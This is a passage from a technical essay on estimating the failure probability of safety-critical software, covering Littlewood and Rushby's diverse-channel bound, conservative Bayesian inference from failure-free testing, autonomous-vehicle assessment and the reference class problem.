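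Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the shared doubt into one extra number, C. It stands for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a defect in shared equipment. They assume that such a fault defeats both channels on every demand. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB if there is no shared fault. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB. The product of the last two is 10⁻⁵, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

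Improving the channels beyond this point lowers the bound very little. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calculates the bound with a PB ten times smaller, and it falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

| PA | PB | C | Bound on system pfd | Share due to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% |

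A rough value is therefore good enough for PB but not for C. If the PB of 10⁻² in the first row should have been 10⁻⁴, the bound is too high by a factor of two. If C should have been 10⁻³, the bound is too low by a factor of about 50.

The value of C is poorly supported. Littlewood and Rushby thought 10⁻⁷ could be plausible because the two channels share little except the critical safety requirements, which the whole safety case examines closely. They raised it to 10⁻⁵ to allow for any remaining connection between the assessor's beliefs, taking the figure from the claim limits that British assessors use. But a claim limit is the smallest probability an assessor will accept, which isn't evidence that the true probability is that low. C is also the smallest number in the calculation, even though it has to cover wrong requirements, which Rushby considers the main source of failure.

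The meaning of C is also unclear. Littlewood and Rushby describe it both as the probability that shared faults exist and as the probability of a common-cause failure. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that both channels ignore broken sensors, and that this would matter on one demand in 5,000. This possibility adds 0.01 × 0.0002, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, to the probability of failure on the next demand. But the formula treats a shared fault as fatal on every demand, so the assessor has to enter 0.01. If C is the probability that shared faults exist, a C of 10⁻⁵ requires 99.999% confidence that the channels share no fault. An assessor who enters 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead must know how often the fault would matter, which nobody can know about a fault they have not identified.

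Shared faults have caused trouble in practice. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the pumping failure and the missing alarm to one mistaken idea about how to judge the computers' health, and they call the emergency essentially a common-cause failure.

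They draw two possible lessons from the dominance of C. One is that people should be sceptical of claims that a failure probability is extremely low, especially when those claims depend on a tiny probability of shared faults. The other is that their own method is too crude for such systems, because it combines true common-cause failures and mere connections between beliefs in one number.

### Where Rushby's figures come from

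PB is the other number that needs support. In 2009 Rushby suggested how an assessor might estimate it for a formally verified channel. He first set a target for B of about 10⁻⁴, which a balanced design would require if channel A had a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The overall figure would then be 10⁻⁸. He proposed dividing most of B's probability of imperfection between wrong formalisation and gaps in the verification, with a small part for unsound tools. He then argued that an assessor could justify figures of about this size.

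| Source of doubt | Suggested probability | What Rushby rests it on |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements or assumptions formalised wrongly | about 10⁻⁴ | Careful, comprehensive challenges to the formal statements |
| Gaps and mismatches in the verification | about 10⁻⁴ | Testing and other scrutiny |
| Unsound verification tools | 10⁻⁵ or smaller | Trusted or verified kernels, or several different checkers |

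These add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the budget. A factor of two hardly matters when the figures are orders of magnitude, but it suggests that they are allowances rather than measurements. A budget starts from the risk a designer will accept, so it is a sensible way to decide where to direct effort, but it doesn't show whether that effort succeeded.

None of the three figures is based on a count of errors. The best data Rushby cites on formalisation come from the exercise in which most of the Z specifications turned out to contain flaws. Those specifications had not been through the challenges he recommends, so the exercise does not refute his 10⁻⁴, but he offers no figures for how many errors the challenges would catch. For gaps, he relies on tests of the finished program but does not say how often gaps escape them. The figure for tools has the most evidence to support it, but the record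 he cites of no escaped false theorems covers only what people noticed, and he does not say how many proofs it includes.

He was initially reluctant to give figures at all, and he expected that attempts to assign numbers to real systems would "reveal areas of difficulty and doubt". Some systems need a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁶ or less, and he left open whether any such assessment could be credible. Three years later he and Littlewood described values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible but chose 10⁻² for their example, explaining that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

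In an earlier paper, Littlewood answered critics who say that nobody can measure a probability of perfection. He agreed that it cannot be measured directly. But engineers rarely measure the secondary system's pfd either, even for safety-critical systems. They could in principle do so by testing, but they rely on expert judgement instead. If regulators accept a judged pfd, he saw no reason to rule out a judged probability of perfection. This shows that the new number is no worse founded than some that assessors already use. It is a modest defence, because there is little evidence that experts judge such risks well.

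Littlewood and Rushby also appeal to experience. Standards for aircraft software mostly prescribe ways of avoiding and finding faults, and software developed under their strictest levels has a very good record. They think these standards are best understood as producing evidence of perfection. But a long record without failures is consistent both with a program that has no faults and with one whose faults extremely rarely cause failures in use.

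### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

C works only if it accounts for every connection between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby argued that it does, because they saw no reason why the difficulty of particular demands should connect a failure of A with an imperfection in B. Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later acknowledged that a failure of A might lead an assessor to think the whole problem is difficult and so lose confidence in B.

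In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) found a way to avoid specifying how an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are connected. The assessor makes a separate claim about each channel, with a level of confidence, then multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. The claims multiply to 10⁻⁸ and the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

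The proof is short. If both claims are true, then pA × pB is below 10⁻⁸, and so is the system's pfd. The conclusion can be false only if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that is at most 15% (5% plus 10%), even if the two doubts are dependent. Littlewood and Povyakalo quote the statistician William Kruskal's warning, "Do not multiply lightly", and reply that in this special case one can.

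But an assessor with 85% confidence in 10⁻⁸ could still have a probability of failure on the next demand of about 0.05, five million times the claimed figure. This is because the rule puts no limit on how bad things are if the claims are false. In the worst case these beliefs allow, there is a 5% chance that both claims are false, A fails on every demand and B is certain to be imperfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo derive the general formula and observe that the result is usually close to the smaller of the two doubts.

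To get a tighter bound, the assessor must believe something more. In one of their examples, an assessor has 95% confidence that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and the same confidence that pB is below 10⁻², and the bound on the average pfd is again about 0.05. If the assessor is also *certain* that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB below 10⁻¹, the bound falls to 10⁻⁵ or less. That certainty is a strong requirement, because an assessor who sees even a small chance that a shared mistake makes A fail on most demands cannot honestly claim it.

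Another of their results partly supports the old habit of compensating for dependence with pessimism. If the assessor adds one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out a belief is) to each average before multiplying, the product is never too low. For the assessor who was unsure how well the developers had understood the problem, this gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, above the correct 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Nobody at Sizewell had a rule for how much pessimism was enough. The new rule applies only when one of the channels might be perfect, and it accounts only for dependence between the assessor's beliefs. For two ordinary channels, the assessor would still have to account for failures that coincide on hard demands.

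### Software that is nearly perfect

Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is at most ε, a number small enough that the channel would probably never fail in its lifetime. In their example, a reactor makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε should be about 10⁻⁴.

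The main motive is that evidence from use cannot separate perfection from a minute pfd, while it can support the claim that a channel is one or the other. The change also answers the complaint that no real system is perfect. If pB now stands for the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Setting ε to zero gives the original result. The new term accounts for the fact that a quasi-perfect B can fail, and the bound pessimistically assumes that A fails whenever B does.

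This makes the choice of ε important. With the reactor's value of 10⁻⁴, the bound on the two-channel system can hardly be lower than 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the Sizewell target, however good channel A is. A channel may be close enough to perfect for its own lifetime but not close enough for the multiplication to help much. Zhao and colleagues use an ε of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ in most of their numerical examples, and an assessor then needs much stronger evidence that channel B meets it.

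### Whether assessors can supply the numbers

A reviewer of the paper by Zhao and colleagues doubted that the simplifications would help in practice. Assessors who could not state their beliefs as a complete probability distribution were now supposed to give a few points on it. The reviewer asked why they would be more willing to do that, since they would face the same legal consequences for a mistake.

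Zhao and colleagues replied that the task is still difficult but much easier than before, because the assessor no longer has to describe how beliefs about the two channels are connected. An assessor who is unsure of the figures can also choose more cautious ones, because every later step errs on the side of safety. The researchers think that assessors who cannot provide even these few figures should decline to speculate, and cannot make trustworthy claims about the system by this method.

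This is a fair answer about the mathematics, but the guarantee that the result is conservative covers only the steps from the assessor's figures to the conclusion. If a starting figure is too optimistic, the conclusion will also be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that assessors often have no ready-made prior beliefs to elicit, and that anyone making a safety claim must justify their starting figures to those who check it.

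According to the abstract of *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, many researchers had argued for using claims of correctness in this way, but the idea had not been adopted in practice when the paper was written. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether confidence that software has no faults, based on the standards it meets, leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation.

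## How much failure-free operation can show

If the shutdown program has handled every demand so far, that is a reason to trust it with the next one. The strength of that reason depends on the number of demands and on what the assessor believed beforehand. On its own, a failure-free record supports a failure probability of roughly one divided by the number of demands, which is far too high for the strictest targets.

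### Why testing alone falls short

A program with a pfd of p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent demands without failing. If p is 10⁻⁴ and n is 30,000, this is about 5%, so 30,000 failure-free demands are fairly strong evidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Equally strong evidence that the pfd is below p takes about 3/p failure-free demands, or 30 million for the Sizewell target of 10⁻⁷. Rushby considers this kind of testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴.

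In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software that runs continuously, such as flight control. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which means an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. If testers run several copies at once and stop at the first failure, the expected length of the test is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies.

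| Copies on test | Expected length of test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The usual figure of 114,000 years is for testing ten copies, and Butler and Finelli thought that testing more would rarely be affordable. Their target of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour is ten times stricter than the familiar aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, for which ten copies would need about 11,400 years. But one failure is weak evidence about a rate, so a convincing test would take longer than the times in the table.

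Fixing faults as the test finds them doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's debugging record and estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met their target, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

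Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the assessor must observe a billion failure-free hours before the chance of another billion reaches 50%.

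An assessor with a favourable opinion of a system needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system had a 50:50 chance of lasting a million hours. Before the test, the assessor put that chance at 46% in one of their examples and at almost 50% in the other.

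Computers have become much faster since then, and testers can now run a small program on many emulators at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had moved the limits. They said they had never set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. They also reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to have a pfd of 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating this would take about three billion failure-free demands, or nearly six years on 1,000 emulators if each demand takes a minute.

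### Combining a test with a belief in perfection

The assessor in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation gave no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero, but someone who has seen a proof may want to give it a lot. Confidence that the rate is zero is rarely enough by itself. In an example from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, an assessor is 90% confident that some aircraft software has no catastrophic fault, but if it does have one, it might fail on 1% of flights. Few people would accept that risk. A modest amount of failure-free flying could rule out a rate as high as 1%, and together with the assessor's initial confidence, that would make the risk acceptable.

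Bayes' theorem can combine the two, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible range of failure rates before the test. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the prior consistent with them that gives the worst answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was among the first papers to use this approach.

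Suppose the assessor of the shutdown program gives a probability of 0.9 that it is perfect and states no other belief. Put the remaining 0.1 on a single pfd, q. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem gives

P(next demand fails) = 0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ).

The assessor has not said what q is, so the calculation uses the worst value. A q of 0.5 is harmless after 10,000 successes, because a program that bad would almost certainly have failed by now. A q of 10⁻⁹ is harmless too, because the next demand is very unlikely to be the one that fails. The worst value lies near 1/n, where failures are rare enough to escape the test but common enough to matter. For 10,000 demands it is about 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, and an imperfect program then has a 35% chance of passing the test. The result is

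0.1 × 0.000104 × 0.353 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.353) ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* proves that spreading the 0.1 over several failure rates can't make the answer worse. Each success moves belief from the higher rates to the lower ones, which improves the forecast and can't happen when there is only one possible rate.

An assessor with no belief in perfection might instead use a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 10,000 successes, this assessor's probability of failure on the next demand is 1/10,002, or about 10⁻⁴. The table also gives results for weaker beliefs in perfection, with the worst q recalculated for each entry.

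| Belief before the test | Probability that the next demand fails | Chance of 10,000 more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 that the program is perfect | at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | at least 97% |
| 0.5 that the program is perfect | at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 83% |
| 0.1 that the program is perfect | at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | at least 48% |
| Uniform prior | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |

Before the test, the first assessor could only put the failure probability at 0.1 or less, so 10,000 successes have lowered the worst case by a factor of about 25,000. But the same test leaves the assessor who started at 0.1 rather than 0.9 with a figure 28 times higher, and no better off than someone with a uniform prior. Anyone can check the number of demands in the test log, whereas the 0.9 is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out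 to be false.

The test also does not necessarily make perfection more likely. In the example, belief in perfection rises from 0.90 to 0.96, but if an imperfect program would have a pfd of only 10⁻¹², 10,000 successes would leave it at 0.90. The worst prior therefore depends on the question. Over a long enough future, the guaranteed chance of never failing falls back to the original 0.9, so anyone who needs the program to work indefinitely still relies on the initial judgement.

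### How cautious the worst case is

A prior can look cautious without being so. If the first assessor keeps the 0.9 but spreads the other 0.1 uniformly over every pfd from 0 to 1, an imperfect program would fail on half of all demands on average, which looks pessimistic. But the test quickly eliminates nearly all of those failure rates, and after 10,000 successes the probability of failure on the next demand is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, some 3,500 times lower than the worst case. The whole difference comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, which no evidence supports.

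Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured the same effect for an assessor who gives no probability to the software being perfect. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd, and assumed the worst-case distribution within each range. The number of failure-free demands required rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges' boundaries.

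Salako and Muhammad answer the objection that the worst case is too pessimistic. In the example, the worst q is near 1/10,000 only because the test had 10,000 demands, and nobody could have held that belief before knowing how the test would go. They reply that the worst-case prior is an interpretation that the assessor's stated beliefs fail to exclude, rather than a representation of what the assessor believes, so an assessor who finds it absurd should say why and add a belief that excludes it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, similarly remove priors that seem generally unreasonable, though they don't claim that the numbers in their examples are realistic.

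A single failure proves that the program is imperfect, and since the assessor in the example said nothing about how bad an imperfect program might be, the worst-case failure probability jumps to almost 1. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* defends this as realistic, because engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly faultless product normally withdraw and fix it, which creates a new product that requires a new argument. To keep using the old one, they need to state more beliefs, such as how likely the pfd is to be low even if it isn't zero.

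### Whether the test resembles real use

All these calculations assume that test demands occur with the same probabilities as real ones. The shutdown program fails when three channels are broken, which happens on one demand in 5,000. A realistic test of 10,000 demands has about an 86% chance of including at least one such case. But if the testers simulate only working channels, the test will never include one. The assessor would then report a failure probability of at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ when the true figure is at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 50 times higher.

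A test result doesn't carry over to a plant where the demands have different probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A belief that the program is perfect does carry over if the new plant makes the same range of demands and requires the same responses, because a perfect program handles every demand correctly, however often it occurs.

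The demands must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that small departures from independence matter a great deal. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered an assessor who is not certain that the outcomes are independent. As successes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is good, but it could also mean that conditions have been easy and that the software will fail when they change.

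### Whether anyone would notice a failure

A test can be called failure-free only if a person or program checks each response and would recognise a wrong one. Testers call this checker an oracle. Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers often makes a test slower than real operation.

The more serious problem is that the oracle may share the program's mistake. Suppose the testers use the formal specification to judge the shutdown program. Because the formula leaves out broken channels, they record a success when a channel is broken and the program does nothing. Their 10,000 demands could be realistic and include several of these cases, and they would still record no failures. They have tested only whether the program meets its specification, which the proof had already established.

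More testing of this kind can't bring the worst-case failure probability below about 0.01 if the assessor sees a 1% chance that the oracle shares a mistake with the program and can't say how often the mistake would matter. To claim anything like 4 × 10⁻⁶, the assessor would have to reduce that 1% to a few in a million by other means. A simulated reactor that shows whether the core overheats might be a better oracle, since it doesn't depend on the formula. It would expose the missing rule about broken channels, but its builders may have misunderstood the reactor too. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 2011 that cheap computing shifts the doubt from the length of the test to the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle.

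### Autonomous vehicles

Researchers have since applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, which nobody expects to be perfect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a well-known RAND study that calculated how many miles a car must drive to demonstrate its safety by road tests alone. It adds two of the assessor's beliefs to the calculation. The first is how confident they are, before any road testing, that the rate of fatal accidents per mile meets the developers' goal. The second is a minimum rate that no car can beat, perhaps 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is faultless. The method allows for a few accidents during the test.

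The initial confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means even when the main driving software relies on machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the amount of road testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some targets will remain out of reach. Their basic calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, although manufacturers keep updating the software during testing.

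Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows how an assessor can follow the method and still be too optimistic. It concerns a monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned movement and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Suppose the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. If the assessor knows only that a failure occurred, roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions are needed to regain 95% confidence in the original claim. If the assessor also knows which kind of failure it was, about 10¹³ are needed, assuming each kind has some tiny minimum probability. Without that assumption, no number is enough, because a sceptic could hold that a good monitor would practically never raise a false alarm, so a single one shows that this monitor is bad.

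Popov had earlier found a similar problem. A conservative calculation that ignored a vehicle's different modes of operation was sometimes more optimistic than one that allowed for them. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method guarantees the worst answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor gives it. For records that don't distinguish the types of failure, they recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence.

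Even detailed records depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a failure. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, often in a simulation, and the answer depends on how they model the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct.

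## Which past cases a new system should be compared with

Conservative Bayesian calculations start from a belief about the program, such as a 90% probability that it is perfect. An assessor might support that belief with the record of earlier programs. If 5% of comparable programs had a critical fault, 5% seems a reasonable probability of imperfection for the next one. But an assessor could group the program with others in many ways, and each group may give a different rate. Philosophers call the group whose rate is applied to the new case a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

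### One program in four groups

Suppose an assessor wants to use the following records to estimate the probability that the shutdown program has at least one critical fault. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Group | Programs | With a critical fault | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety software | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Formally verified software | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| The same team's products | 50 | 1 | 2% |
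| Programs whose specifications combine several sensors | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The shutdown program belongs to all four groups in the table, and each group's rate is counted correctly, so the records support four answers between 2% and 30%. If the other channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, Littlewood and Rushby's bound for the two-channel system is 2 × 10⁻⁵ using the lowest rate and 3 × 10⁻⁴ using the highest.

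The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. That rules out "all safety software", since verified software is a narrower group, but it doesn't settle the choice between the team's products and the multi-sensor programs, because neither group contains the other. The assessor could look at the overlap. If the team wrote two of the ten multi-sensor programs, the error rate in the overlap is either 0 or 50%, since the team has had only one faulty program, but two cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Adding a few more details, such as the reactor design, narrows the group to the shutdown program alone.

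The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified systems, two were in the specifications, according to a blog summary of *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, and none were in the verified protocols. The three systems therefore look very good if only errors in the proofs count, but bad if they are judged as complete products. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the law, where an AI system may be unlikely to cause harm in one interaction but much more likely to harm somebody over a year. No choice of comparison group accounts for hazards that nobody has thought of, because no record includes them.

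### Why degrees of belief do not avoid the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of every leading interpretation of probability face this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how somebody divides the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so somebody has to specify the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, but the set-up that produced the shutdown program could be this team's process or formal verification in general.

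An assessor who reports a subjective degree of belief needs no reference class if the only requirement is that their beliefs obey the probability axioms, but 2% and 30% are then equally acceptable. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why anyone should rely on such a probability when making decisions. If beliefs must also fit the known error rates, the assessor has to decide which rate to fit. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

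Hájek's own solution is to treat all probability as conditional. The probability that a program has a fault can be 2% given that this team wrote it and 30% given that its specification combines several sensors, without contradiction. He concedes that this leaves open which condition to use when making a decision. The natural choice is to condition on everything the assessor knows about the program, but no other program fits that whole description, so the assessor still has to judge which similarities matter.

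*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a problem. It treats a probability as a model's prediction, so it is no more puzzling for two models to disagree than for two mortality tables to give different ratios. This explains how both figures can be legitimate, but a regulator still has to pick a model. When people make many predictions, they can use the results to guide that choice. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can then make the problem much smaller, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Insurers make many predictions, but the assessor of a single reactor program is dealing with an individual case.

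### Learning from a team's earlier products

Companies often ask regulators to trust a new system because similar ones they built have worked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turned this argument into a calculation. They assume that a development process produces perfect programs at some unknown rate θ. The evidence is that k products from the process have each handled n demands without failure. In the simplest version, every imperfect program has the same pfd, π. A product passes if it is perfect, or if it is imperfect and lucky, so

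P(all k products pass) = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ.

This is larger when θ is larger, so a flawless record shifts belief towards better processes. As in other conservative Bayesian calculations, the assessor states only a few beliefs, here about θ, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with them.

If the assessor says only that there is a 5% chance θ is below 90%, the record does not help. The worst prior puts all its weight at 90% or just below, where a flawless record is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. The calculation becomes useful once the assessor adds that there is a 10% chance θ is below 99%.

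| Earlier products | Demands handled by each | pfd of an imperfect program | Doubt that θ is at least 90% | Doubt that θ is at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.8% | 9.8% |

Longer records for the same ten products add almost nothing, because 10,000 demands would already have exposed almost any program with a pfd of 10⁻³. More products help a great deal with the weaker claim. But even 50 flawless products leave a 5.3% doubt about whether the process gets 99% of its programs right, and Rushby's figure for errors of formalisation was 1 in 10,000, far below the 1% error rate which that claim allows.

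Real records may also contain much less data than these. Suppose 50 reactors, each with 100 demands in its lifetime, all ran programs with the broken-channel fault, which causes a failure on one demand in 5,000. There would still be a 37% chance that none of the programs ever failed.

Zhao and colleagues then drop the unrealistic assumption that all imperfect programs are equally bad. A flawless record could then also mean that the process produces programs with faults too rare to show up. If the assessor states very few beliefs, a flawless record can even increase their doubt. In one example, ten flawless products raise the doubt that θ is at least 90% from 5% to 5.7%, because the worst prior includes a process with θ just below 90% whose imperfect programs all pass.

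To avoid this, the assessor must also state a firm upper limit on the chance that the process produces a program that is imperfect but passes. Zhao and colleagues imagine a plant operator and a regulator negotiating over the figures, with 50 earlier products as evidence. The regulator starts with a 10% doubt. If the limit is 0.98%, the doubt falls to 0.12%, but if the limit is 9.8%, the doubt rises to 11%. The assessor can't get this limit from the operating record, because the programs it concerns look perfect.

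The calculation also requires that the earlier products and the new one are independent draws from the same population. Zhao and colleagues think this is most believable for a product line in which the same team uses the same methods under similar budgets and deadlines, so that results differ only by chance. They are more sceptical of a broad group, such as all programs of a certain size written to a certain standard. A little more investigation would probably reveal systematic differences between its members, some of the failure reports may be unreliable, and the assessor may have heard mainly about successes.

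A narrower group of past cases makes a more believable comparison but contains fewer cases, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that many companies could produce 50 similar products. Products in the same line also reuse code and requirements. If all 50 inherit the shutdown formula, they share its omission, so their records are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

An assessor could also estimate the probability of imperfection from a single component installed in many plants, treating each plant as a draw from a population of environments. This could supply many more cases, but it gives the probability that the component is imperfect in a randomly chosen plant. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor can't multiply that probability by the other channel's probability of failure on demand in one particular plant.

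### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used a much broader reference class, published scientific work, to question very small risk estimates. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

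P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a 10⁻³ chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10⁻³ chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

This is about a thousand times the stated risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the report's own figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total. In the extreme case of a formal proof, if "sound" includes the specification and the world model, P(X|A) is zero and all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

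Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate the chance of a flaw. In a large database of biomedical papers, the raw retraction rate was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers who measured that rate estimated that it would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. Each of these rates gives a different estimate of risk when the other figures stay the same.

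| Source of the error rate | Chance of a flaw | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw retraction rate | 0.0063% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Retraction rate adjusted for scrutiny | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Errors in statistical results | 11% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Retractions have since become a worse guide to honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues set fraud aside and cited a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. The publisher's blog post *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) lists the main reasons across the industry in 2025 as compromised peer review or paper mills, citation manipulation, and manipulated images or data. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that the retraction rate doubles about every five years and varies greatly between fields.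 Some of the growth may be a good sign. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of the Retraction Watch database, thinks it means that the record is being cleaned up, according to The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* (2026). When journals catch more fraud, the retraction rate rises, but an argument about a particle collider doesn't become less reliable.

Colliders were Ord and colleagues' main test case. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could turn the Earth into a different kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, partly because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. That analysis has about 30 steps, and a 10⁻⁴ chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

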